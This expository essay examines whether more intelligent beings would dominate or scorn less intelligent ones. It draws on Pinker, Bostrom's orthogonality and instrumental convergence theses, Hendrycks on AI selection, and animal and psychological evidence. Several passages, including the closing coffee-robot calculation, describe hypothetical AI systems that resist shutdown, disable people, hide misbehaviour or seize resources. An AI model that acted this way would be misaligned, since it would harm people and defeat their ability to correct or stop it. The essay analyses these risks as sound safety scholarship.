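# Does greater intelligence lead to domination of, or contempt for, less intelligent beings?

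## What the question asks

Many people assume that a being much more intelligent than humans would rule them, look down on them, or both. The assumption is common in science fiction and in discussions of how humans might fare beside more intelligent machines. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence (AI) research, gave a famous example. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot, reports his view that once computers ran a country's economy or its nuclear defences, humans might never get control back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. He added that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

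It is uncertain whether Minsky said exactly that. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early predictions about AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, gives several reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, one of the scientists behind the robot, complained that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky wrote a long denial of quotations attributed to him, and later said the article's forecast of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years was "made up". Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy of the denial, so it remains unclear whether Minsky also disowned the line about pets. American Heritage (2001) dates the remark to 1967 and gives it a harsher form, in which computers "won't even keep us as pets".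 In this version the machines have no use for humans, whereas in the *Life* version humans depend on an owner who at least wants them around.

The remark combines several claims, and Darrach's article contains more. In the article, machines gain control because people hand it to them, not because they seize it. Businesses, generals and diplomats turn decisions over to computers for the sake of speed and cost, until taking the decisions back would do too much harm (Minsky compares switching off a system that runs an economy to cutting off the country's food supply). A computer able to write its own programs might also write one that overrode its ethical instructions, and Darrach sees "no question of computer malice" in that. People at Project MAC, Minsky's laboratory, expected a machine more intelligent than man to shake people's sense of their own worth, which is a prediction about what humans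 would think of themselves, not about what the machine would think of them. Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, told Darrach which side he would take if humans and machines came into conflict: "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise." His answer comes close to a different kind of claim, about who deserves to prevail.

In a 1963 passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described the common worry about what to do if machines "get smarter than we are and start to take over". The dispute is over whether greater intelligence leads to taking over. Shannon did not examine this; he replied that the problem was a long way off, if it ever arose. Minsky was more careful in another passage, in *The Mind of the Machine*. He thought it unreasonable to expect machines to come close to human intelligence and then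 stop, but he left open "whether or not we could retain some sort of control of the machines". A person can be confident that machines will become more intelligent than humans and still be quite unsure who will be in charge afterwards.

### The terms

*Intelligence* here is the ability to find effective ways to achieve goals across many situations. A traveller whose train fails to arrive shows intelligence when she works out a route by two buses and a borrowed bicycle, and she shows more of it if she is just as good at settling a quarrel between neighbours. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) takes this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

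This meaning of "intelligence" does not include any particular goal. The psychologist Steven Pinker takes the same view: Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, defines intelligence as an ability to find new means to a goal and concludes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". One might suspect a trick here, since a definition that leaves goals out seems to settle in advance that clever beings need not want to rule. It settles less than that. Being tall is not the same as being heavy, and yet tall people do tend to weigh more. Whether intelligence and certain goals go together in fact is still open after the definition, and somebody has to find out. (In everyday speech "intelligent" sometimes also covers wisdom about what is worth wanting. Under that usage a brilliant tyrant would count as not very intelligent, and it would be much harder even to state the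 question.)

Goals can be final or instrumental. A woman sets her alarm for five so that she can catch the early train and spend the day with her sister. Spending the day with her sister is a *final goal*, something she wants for its own sake. Getting up at five is an *instrumental goal*, which she pursues only because it helps her achieve the final goal, and she would drop it if her sister lived next door.

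*Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes, including against the will of others. A landlord has power over a tenant because he can decline to renew her lease, even in years when he renews it. *Domination*, in the ordinary sense, is actual control of another being without regard to its interests or will. A husband dominates his wife if he holds all the money and decides which friends she may see. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the word more widely, for the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another's choices, whether or not anyone uses that capacity. A *wish to dominate* is a final goal or drive to stand above others and control them. A playground bully has such a wish if he takes a smaller boy's cap, which he has no use for, and throws it over the fence.

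The last two terms, contempt and indifference, are attitudes that people often confuse. *Contempt* means ranking another as low and therefore withholding regard, as when a senior surgeon will not answer a question because the person asking is "only a porter". *Indifference* means giving another's interests no weight, without hostility or scorn. For example, a driver who kills insects on his windscreen does not feel contempt for them, because he is not thinking about them.

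### Five claims

With these terms in hand, the assumption that greater intelligence leads to rule or scorn divides into five claims:

1. A more intelligent being will want to dominate less intelligent ones.
2. It will seek power over them for some other reason.
3. It will be able to get that power.
4. It will despise them or ignore them.
5. It is entitled to rule them.

An argument for or against one of these usually doesn't affect the others. Pinker, for example, uses his definition of intelligence to argue against the idea that intelligent machines would want to depose their masters. Goals are extraneous to intelligence, he writes, and the lust for conquest is a product of natural selection in one species of primate. But he also considers a machine so good at one of its goals, such as commandeering energy, that it endangers people. His definition doesn't rule out this danger, because such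 a machine has no wish to dominate anybody. He argues instead that progress is slow and that designers will have plenty of time to build in safeguards. That forecast could be wrong even if his point about the concept of intelligence is right.

Motive and ability are also separate. A man may want to dominate everyone he meets and have no means of doing so. Sparrow considers the reverse case. He takes the pets remark at face value, asks what would be wrong with a friendly superintelligence, and answers that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Whether or not this objection succeeds, it depends only on the machine's power and would apply even if the machine had the best intentions. Contempt and power can also exist without each other, since a clever prisoner can despise his guards and most people who keep a dog are fond of it. If Minsky did say what *Life* printed, he was describing a superior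 being with total control and some affection, rather than contempt.

A more intelligent being will end up in charge only if it can gain power and has a reason to use it. That reason could be a wish to dominate or some other goal. Contempt is not necessary, though it could remove a restraint, since a being with no regard for others has one less reason to hold back. Indifference would have the same effect.

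The claim about entitlement concerns what is right, whereas the other four concern what will happen and can be informed by evidence about people, animals and machines. A burglar who outwits a lock can enter the house, but nobody thinks this gives him a right to it. Likewise, proof that a superintelligence would rule humanity would not show that it ought to. Anyone who draws that conclusion must add and defend a moral premise, perhaps that the best judge of what should be done may do it without asking.

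### How strong is "leads to"?

Each of the four factual claims can also be made in stronger or weaker forms, and much disagreement comes from people holding different forms of the same claim. Someone who says that intelligence leads to a wish to dominate, or "entails" it, could mean that every possible intelligent being has the wish, that most possible ones do, or that those likely to exist do. They could also mean only that intelligence makes the wish possible.

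The claim about every possible intelligent being is the strongest and the easiest to refute, because one coherent counterexample defeats it, even an imaginary one. Imagine a mind far better than any human at finding means to ends, whose only final goal is to prove theorems in geometry. If that description contains no contradiction, then intelligence does not by its nature include a wish to dominate. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, implies that there are many such counterexamples. A defender who thinks the description hides a contradiction would have to show where it is. The geometer might still want more computers and take them from people who were using them, but this supports the claim about seeking power for other reasons. A counterexample to that claim would need to be a mind whose goals gave it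 no use for power over others.

The geometer does not refute a claim about most possible minds, because such a claim allows exceptions. But "most" requires some way of counting, and there is no obvious way to count possible minds, which may well be infinite in number. Counting them by their goals might give a different answer from counting them by their designs. A critic could therefore try to show either that minds without the trait are common on any sensible count, or that no count is sensible enough to support the word "most".

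The minds likely to exist are a much smaller group, and the way they come about determines what they are like. Evolution, upbringing and deliberate design each produce only a small fraction of possible minds. So a claim can be true of most possible minds but false of likely ones, or the reverse. Similarly, most possible arrangements of a tonne of steel and glass will not roll, but nearly every car that leaves a factory does. Refuting the claim about likely minds requires knowing something about the process that produces them, which a thought experiment cannot supply.

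The weakest reading is that intelligence makes domination or contempt possible, as literacy makes forgery possible. A single real case is enough to establish it. Refuting it would require showing either that no intelligent being could behave that way, or that intelligence contributes nothing because less intelligent creatures, such as hens with their pecking order, do it equally well. In human history, the weak reading is hardly in doubt for domination, since running an empire takes considerable intelligence from at least some of its administrators.

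The weaker readings also matter in practice, because a mere possibility can justify precautions when the loss would be large enough. People lock their doors although most passers-by are not burglars. Pinker, writing of a villain who builds an army of robots, objects that disasters are easy to imagine and that one should multiply out the probabilities of all the steps they require. Both points seem right, so deciding how worried to be requires an estimate of how likely a disaster is. Refuting the claim about every possible mind does not provide that estimate, and neither does describing a possible catastrophe.

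### An adult and a small child

A father is much more intelligent than his three-year-old daughter, and we can test all five claims at once on this familiar relationship.

Most fathers don't want to dominate their toddlers and get no satisfaction from being superior to them. This is enough to refute the claim that every more intelligent being wants to dominate the less intelligent ones around it. Some parents do want to dominate their children, and they do great harm.

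The father does seek power over the child for other reasons throughout the day. He puts a lock on the cupboard with the bleach in it and holds her wrist at the kerb. Some of this serves her interests, and some serves his own, such as getting out of the house by eight. His greater intelligence doesn't determine whether he uses this power well or badly, since it can help him find better ways both to keep her safe and to frighten her into silence.

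A father can certainly get power over his young daughter, but intelligence explains only part of it. He is also five times her weight, he has the money and the keys, and the law backs him. A more intelligent but frail grandfather might be unable to stop her from running into the road. Less intelligent beings can also have power over more intelligent ones, as when an infant who can only cry gets two adults out of bed at three in the morning.

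Contempt is usually absent. When the girl announces that the moon is following the car, her father is more likely to be charmed than scornful, although he knows how wrong she is. Mild indifference is more common, as when adults discuss where a child will spend the summer without including her. So a very large gap in understanding can exist without contempt, but an observer who looked only for contempt would miss that adults sometimes ignore the child's wishes.

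Most people think the father is entitled to decide some things for his daughter, but few would base that right on his intelligence alone. A brilliant stranger has no right to take her home from the park, even if he would raise her better. The father's authority also ends when she grows up, even if she never becomes as clever as he is, whereas a right based on superior intelligence would then last for life.

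The example of the father and his daughter disproves the claim that every possible intelligent being would want to dominate less intelligent beings or feel contempt for them, because one counterexample is enough. It is much weaker evidence about which superior minds are likely to exist. The father was once three himself, expects his daughter to become his equal, and descends from a very long line of animals that looked after their young. Pinker traces the despot's appetite for conquest to natural selection, which could also explain a parent's tenderness, so a mind with a different history might have neither.

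## Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

People who expect clever machines to want power may be generalising from themselves. Pinker makes this charge when he complains that stories of machine takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued along the same lines in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. The reasoning they share with Pinker runs as follows:

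1. Intelligence supplies means to goals, and does not supply the goals.
2. Humans have a wish to dominate because natural selection produced it in certain primates.
3. AI systems did not pass through natural selection.
4. So an AI system, however intelligent, need not have a wish to dominate.

Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence is only a means, like horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight. They think people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because intelligence was a key to social dominance among our often violent ancestors. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, likewise holds that in human brains reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals". He attributes the drive to conquer to the history of one species, and so rejects the inference that because humans used their intelligence to domesticate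 or exterminate less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies enslaved or annihilated others, a very intelligent machine would do the same to us. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he adds that a designed intelligent system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, creatures in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner* who use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners.

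The claim about means and goals is enough to conclude that an AI system *need not* wish to dominate, because if intelligence never supplies goals, no amount of it guarantees that wish. Zador and LeCun use the claims about primates and the history of AI to support a stronger conclusion, that AI systems *will not* have the wish. They ask why a sentient AI would want to take over the world, and answer that it wouldn't.

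The stronger conclusion needs an extra assumption, which is that natural selection is the only way to acquire such a wish. A man who has never been near the sea can still drown in a river. Somebody might build a domineering machine on purpose. Competition among AI systems might do to them what competition among primates did to us, or they might pick the wish up from human writing. (Seeking power merely as a means, the point on which the computer scientist Stuart Russell challenged LeCun, is a separate matter.)

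### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states and briefly defends the orthogonality thesis, a more careful version of the claim that intelligence does not supply goals. Bostrom asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Each point is a possible agent, and either value can change while the other stays fixed. A superintelligence could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or of calculating the digits of pi for ever.

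Bostrom limits the thesis to "more or less" any level of intelligence and "more or less" any goal because he allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system, such as a thermostat, may lack the memory for complicated motives. We can say that an agent has a goal only if the goal is connected to how the agent makes decisions, and this takes some processing power. And an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

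The exception about complicated motives matters for domination because wanting to stand above others seems to require some grasp of who they are and how one compares with them. A certain amount of intelligence may therefore be necessary for the wish to dominate, at least in its more elaborate human forms, but it doesn't follow that more intelligence produces the wish.

A critic might reply that a truly rational being would see that domination is wrong, or pointless, and would therefore not want it. Bostrom avoids this dispute because he too uses "intelligence" only for skill in finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is wholly indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational.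 But the man could be an excellent planner who books all his dental work for Tuesdays and gets a discount for doing without the anaesthetic. Whatever is wrong with him, it isn't a lack of intelligence in Bostrom's sense. (Whether knowledge of moral truths could make a mind kind is a further dispute, and the thesis leaves it open.)

A more direct objection is that any sufficiently intelligent being might arrive at certain beliefs that would by themselves make it want certain things. This objection fails if David Hume was right that a belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom adds that his thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced, or it might be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. Its mind might even be so alien that it contained nothing we would recognise as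 a belief or a desire.

The thesis supports Pinker's premise, but it doesn't show that intelligent machines will be kind, because if intelligence can go with more or less any goal, it can also go with cruelty or indifference. Bostrom says in a footnote that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, but that this doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal that respects humans. Pinker's remark that a designed system could "just as easily" be a shmoo is a claim about what is easy or likely, so it needs separate support. If anything, Bostrom expects that simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to build in than human-like values.

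Bostrom and Pinker both warn against reading human motives into other minds. Bostrom quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently assumed, without questioning it, that a giant insect would find her attractive. Pinker sees the same mistake in the fear that machines will lust for power. It is equally a mistake to assume that any intelligent being would be moved by a child crying.

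### Does competition breed selfish machines?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks AI systems are starting to undergo natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. AI agents can differ in their goals and their skill at planning, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers and rival firms adopt some designs more than others. Web browsers have already gone through a similar process. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft, which made Internet Explorer, now offers a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

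To explain why selfish systems would spread, Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AI agents different rules. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may rarely use its extra freedom, but it can commit a crime when doing so would be profitable and go unnoticed. Its company does better, and competitors copy the design. AI systems may pass through many generations in the time humans need for one, so this process could be very fast.

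Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a special sense, for behaviour that spreads an organism's or a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. Male lions fit this definition when they kill cubs fathered by other males, as they often do, because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner. By one estimate, these killings account for a quarter of cub deaths. The lancet liver fluke also fits. It is a parasite that takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's case, counts an AI that puts people out of work as selfish even if it has no idea what a human is.

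These examples are evidence against the idea that intelligence makes creatures domineering. A fluke is among the least intelligent animals, yet it controls the ant with no regard for the ant's interests. If Hendrycks is right, humans could lose control to systems that are just good at spreading, some of which want nothing from us. He expects the most successful agents to seek power and resist shutdown, but mainly because power and survival help them achieve their other goals. His argument therefore gives more support to the claim that machines will end up in control than to the claim that they will enjoy having it.

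In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, they pass on their traits, and some leave more puppies than others. But humans decide which dogs breed and have mostly chosen gentle, obedient ones, and a dog that attacks people is likely to be killed. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". His premises are true of any selection that meets Lewontin's conditions, but his conclusion holds only for blind selection, which no intelligent being directs.

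A little mathematics makes the disagreement clearer. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general description of how traits become more or less common. If copies resemble their originals perfectly, it reduces to

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

where *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and Cov(*w*, *z*) measures whether individuals with more of the trait also leave more copies. Take two AI systems, one with a selfishness of 1 and one with a selfishness of 0, so that the average is 0.5. If the selfish system leaves three copies and the docile one leaves a single copy, the new average is 0.75. If customers prefer the docile system and the numbers are reversed, the new average is 0.25. Both cases are selection in Lewontin's sense. The equation cannot tell us which of them we are in, because that depends on who or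 what decides how many copies each system leaves.

Boudry and Friederich argue that, at present, people do most of the selecting among AI systems. Engineers redesign systems in large leaps, borrow ideas from competitors and choose which models to release. When they wrote, GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. They don't claim that such control makes AI safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would have "domesticated" them in the technical sense that people controlled the selection.

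Hendrycks would answer that competition stops developers from choosing what they would prefer. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while companies and countries competed. Passengers wanted safe flights and regulators demanded them. The bombing of a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and helped bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is different because it has so many uses that nobody can list in advance how it might go wrong, and because its designers understand its inner workings poorly. But they point out that people bred docile animals for thousands of years without knowing what DNA was.

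The comparison with airlines is weaker than it looks because everybody hears about a plane crash, but a machine's slight tendency to put its own survival first might not show until much later. Breeders could select against aggression without knowing any genetics because they could see which dogs bit. Hendrycks notes that a product can also spread by merely *appearing* useful. Boudry and Friederich address the worry that an AI might hide its selfishness to survive selection. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so hiding doesn't explain how it became selfish.

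This reply works well against deliberate deception, but less well if nobody intends to deceive. Cuckoo eggs fool other birds because hosts threw out those that looked wrong, without any cuckoo planning it. Developers who remove every system that visibly misbehaves could similarly be left with systems whose misbehaviour is hard to see. That would be a reason to expect hidden faults, but not yet a reason to expect a wish to dominate in particular. To expect that, one would have to explain why domineering systems do better with customers than helpful ones.

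Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing time would have "gone feral" and might well evolve a drive for dominance. Even then, very intelligent systems might plan their own development rather than leave it to blind competition. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular account of the paper, Boudry (2025) reports that the exchange made him take such evolutionary scenarios more seriously. It also made Friederich, who was the more worried of the two, less worried about this route to disaster, though he remains concerned about others. So the statement that AI systems have not undergone natural selection is true of how people currently develop them, but could become false if people developed them differently.

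### Drives at second hand

Domestication doesn't always remove an animal's earlier instincts. Boudry points out that dogs still sometimes bite, and a docile cow will struggle when someone tries to slaughter it. AI systems have no wild ancestors whose instincts they could inherit, but language models learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text, nearly all of it written by humans. On Pinker's account, human reasoning comes bundled with a wish to dominate rivals, and a model might learn that wish from the text.

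In 2012, Bostrom considered a related possibility, that a digital mind made by copying a human brain in fine detail might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them after being made far more intelligent. He urged caution even in this case, because the copying or the later improvements could easily corrupt the motives. Text is a much poorer copy of a human mind, since it records what people said about their ambitions along with what they said about many unrelated subjects.

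Language models seem to pick up some behaviour from the human writing they are trained on. To predict what a scheming courtier will say next, a model needs some working representation of scheming. Boudry mentions chatbots that encouraged suicide or urged a journalist to leave his spouse, which their makers then tried frantically to stop. This behaviour more likely came from human writing, which is full of people saying such things, than from any designer's intention.

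But a model can write Iago's lines without having Iago's desires, and a model that has learned from tyrants has also learned from nurses, from people who gave up power, and from many thousands of pages condemning tyranny. Evidence of a wish to dominate, rather than an ability to play the part, would be a steady tendency to take control across different tasks, when nobody had asked for a domineering character and taking control made the task harder. An occasional menacing reply is weak evidence of such a wish, but it does show that a system with no evolutionary history can behave in ways we associate with evolved creatures. The fact that a machine did not evolve therefore doesn't establish that it won't behave that way. If a machine did acquire a wish to dominate by learning from text, the wish would come from its training material rather than its intelligence. Greater intelligence might help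 it act on the wish, but might equally help it understand the pages that condemn it.

### Elephants and apes

Zador and LeCun suggest that we would see no inevitable link between intelligence and dominance if we had descended from elephants or orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals. They write that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance, although males occasionally fight over them.

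Male and female elephants belong to the same species and have similar brains, so a difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain why males fight for rank and females don't. Both also descend from the same long line of survivors, so natural selection doesn't give every clever animal a drive for dominance. It produces that drive where dominance is an advantage, as it is for a male who has to defeat his rivals in order to mate. This refines the claim about primates. It also means that saying AI "did not evolve" leaves open whether dominating others is an advantage when people train and select the machines.

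Asian elephants are a convenient example, however, because female African savannah elephants do have ranks. Older females generally rank above younger ones, and the oldest often leads the family. They are not noticeably more or less intelligent than Asian elephants.

Chimpanzees and bonobos make a better test because they are each other's closest relatives, are equally closely related to us, and have broadly similar mental abilities. Male chimpanzees compete persistently for rank, outrank females, and sometimes band together to kill members of neighbouring groups. Among bonobos, females often hold the highest positions, largely because they support one another against males, and neighbouring groups can meet and feed together. So two species of about equal intelligence differ greatly in how they compete for power and treat their neighbours, although bonobos still have ranks and the males still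 fight.

The evidence from bonobos also weakens two of the sceptics' own claims. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence, but female bonobos often outrank males, so testosterone can hardly be the full explanation. Pinker finds it telling that people who predict disaster from artificial intelligence rarely imagine it developing "along female lines", with no desire to dominate. But female bonobos achieve dominance through alliances, which suggests that development along female lines can include a good deal of it.

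Hierarchy is also common among much less intelligent animals. In *Social brains and divides*, Ligneul, Girard and Dreher (2017) describe dominance hierarchies as ubiquitous among animals and say that they arise from social competition and govern the control of resources. Dominance therefore doesn't require high intelligence, and the female Asian elephants suggest that high intelligence isn't enough to produce it. In all of these cases, field workers can record which animal gives way to which, but not the motives involved. A chimpanzee that drives another out of a fig tree may care about his rank or may only want the food.

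### Clever people

Researchers can ask humans whether they wish to dominate others, although people may not answer truthfully. Psychologists have done so most often by studying the "dark triad", three personality traits that involve exploiting others. Machiavellianism is a tendency to manipulate others coldly, narcissism is an inflated sense of superiority, and psychopathy combines callousness with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. A need to dominate others is one of the features these traits share, but they are not quite the same as a wish to dominate.

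*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) found almost no relationship between intelligence and the Dark Triad traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. It pooled 48 samples with 10,313 participants, nearly all from the United States and Canada. The average correlations lay between −.05 and .03, and a correlation of .05 accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the differences between people. The results therefore supported neither the "evil genius" hypothesis, that intelligent people are more exploitative because they can get away with it, nor the opposite hypothesis, that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they can't succeed by more respectable means.

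A larger meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, drew on 143 studies and reached much the same result:

| Trait | Average correlation with intelligence | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −.075 | 34,253 |
| Machiavellianism | .024 | 1,901 |
| Narcissism | .025 | 2,634 |

Only psychopathy correlated reliably with intelligence. The correlation came from the impulsive and criminal side of the trait, since superficial charm and grandiosity were unrelated to intelligence.

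The question is not closed, partly because the averages conceal variation between groups. In the samples that O'Boyle and colleagues pooled, Machiavellianism correlated slightly positively with intelligence among students (.079) and slightly negatively among other adults (−.043). *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites a more recent meta-analysis, by Stanek and Ones, that did link Machiavellianism to fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Many of the measures are also self-report questionnaires. If cleverer manipulators are better at giving innocent answers, the true correlation is higher than the measured one.

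Another measure, social dominance orientation, sounds closer to the question but is in one respect further from it, because a correlation between it and intelligence, in either direction, would reflect attitudes to social order more than a personal wish to rule. It measures agreement with statements such as "We should not push for group equality", an item that *Prejudice Formation in Childhood* quotes from the standard 16-item scale. Bergh, Sidanius and Sibley (2015), in *Dimensions of Social Dominance*, report evidence that the scale mixes a preference for dominance with a dislike of equality. Someone at the bottom of a hierarchy can approve of it without wanting to command anyone, and someone who ruthlessly pursues power at work can sincerely favour equality between groups. The same problem applies to authoritarian attitudes, because scales for them partly measure respect for authority,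 which is at least as much a willingness to obey as a wish to be obeyed. PsyPost's *Adolescents with authoritarian leanings exhibit weaker cognitive ability and emotional intelligence* reports that these attitudes are more common among less able adolescents on both the political left and right.

Emotion seems to predict who seeks dominance better than intelligence does. In two samples, *Shedding light on social dominance within the affective neuroscience personality scales* found that social dominance correlated at .36 and .42 with a disposition to anger, and at −.15 and −.22 with a disposition to care for others. The correlations with anger are several times larger than any of the average correlations between intelligence and the dark triad, although the comparison is rough because the scales differ. These results fit Pinker's view that the wish to dominate belongs to a motivational system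 separate from reasoning, though humans have both.

The weak correlation found in human studies is evidence against the idea that intelligence by itself generates a wish to dominate. If it did, we would expect to see some trace of this among people who differ widely in intelligence. But we can't infer from these studies what other kinds of minds would want, because all the people studied have human brains and a human evolutionary history. We would learn more about another mind's goals by looking at what gave it those goals. Bostrom observes that Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill, a philosopher and a bawdy comedian, seem very different to us but would be close neighbours in the space of all possible minds.

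Correlations can also change when a sample includes a wider range of people. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* pooled the raw data from seven studies, most of which had found correlations near −.1 between intelligence and psychopathy. The correlation in the combined sample of 966 people was −.32, possibly because each study had covered only a narrow range of scores. Since combining seven groups of humans can change the result that much, these correlations are a weak basis for confident predictions about a superintelligence.

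A correlation of zero means that very intelligent people are about as likely as anyone else to be narcissists or manipulators. Intelligence neither creates nor removes the wish to dominate, and a clever person who has that wish is likely to be better at acting on it.

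## Seeking power as a means to other goals

An agent may control others for the sake of a goal that has nothing to do with them. For example, a county council that wants a bypass may legally force a farmer to sell a field that lies in the way, and nobody on the council needs to enjoy pushing farmers around. Pinker, Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems have no wish to dominate because they never went through the evolution that gave some primates one. Even if they are right, their argument doesn't cover control sought as a means to another goal.

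In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems were likely to have certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for example, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want.

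An agent can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it survives and keeps that goal. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources also help. These are Bostrom's five convergent goals, and he allows exceptions. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, for which it has little further use. An agent with reliable advisers may not need more knowledge of its own, and one with equally strong competitors may lose more by expanding than it gains.

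The standard illustration is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It has no feelings about humans, but they use steel, land and energy that could go into making more paperclips, and they might also switch it off or change its goal. Bostrom makes the same point about a machine that only calculates the digits of pi, since it could turn any amount of matter into computers. He thinks even a modest goal might not be safe, because an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then keep acquiring resources to check the count, as long as the extra checking didn't take away anything it cared about. Such an agent will cooperate with people while that is the best way to achieve its goal. If it came to expect more from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

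None of this involves hostility. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are most concerned that a superintelligence might harm us as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance by using up resources we need. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with people who flood an anthill while building a hydroelectric scheme, without malice towards ants.

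Bostrom says that greater intelligence makes an agent more likely to notice what would help it achieve the goals it already has, not that it adds a new final goal such as dominating others. We may therefore be able to predict some of what a very intelligent agent will do even if we know almost nothing about what it ultimately wants.

### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves a 2019 Facebook thread in which several well-known researchers argued about an article LeCun had written with Zador and posted there. Commenter Elliot Olds began by saying that the people most worried about AI think power and survival are useful for almost any goal, including making money on the stock market, not that AI will have an urge for power. He said he had never seen LeCun address this argument.

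Stuart Russell supported Olds with the example of an imaginary robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee then includes pressing the button. Russell pointed out that he had given the robot no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and he called the result "a simple mathematical observation".

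Zador questioned whether pressing the button is the best plan, since humans might retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee-fetching robot. He added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button is the best plan in the case he had described, and that Zador had described a different case. He also said that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador then compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely answer.

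Some numbers show what each of them is right about. Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot, and let *p* be the chance that the person switches it off if it leaves her alone. If it disables her, there is a chance *q* that somebody stops it and it gets no coffee. Its designers may also have built in a penalty, *c*, for disabling people. The robot disables her if

(1 − *q*) − *c* > 1 − *p*

which is the same as saying that *q* and *c* together come to less than *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.01, so that leaving her alone is worth 0.99.

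| Chance that somebody stops the robot (*q*) | Penalty (*c*) | Value of disabling her | Value of leaving her alone | Does the robot disable her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.99 | No |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.979 | 0.99 | No |

Russell's case has no risk and no penalty. Zador's protector robots raise *q*, the chance of failure, and five per cent is enough to keep the person safe. But *q* depends on how able the robot is compared with whoever might stop it. Suppose a cleverer robot reduces *q* to 0.001 by waiting until nobody else is in the house and cutting the telephone line first. It now disables her, although its goal has not changed. The less able robot left her alone because disabling her was too risky, and greater ability removed most of that risk.

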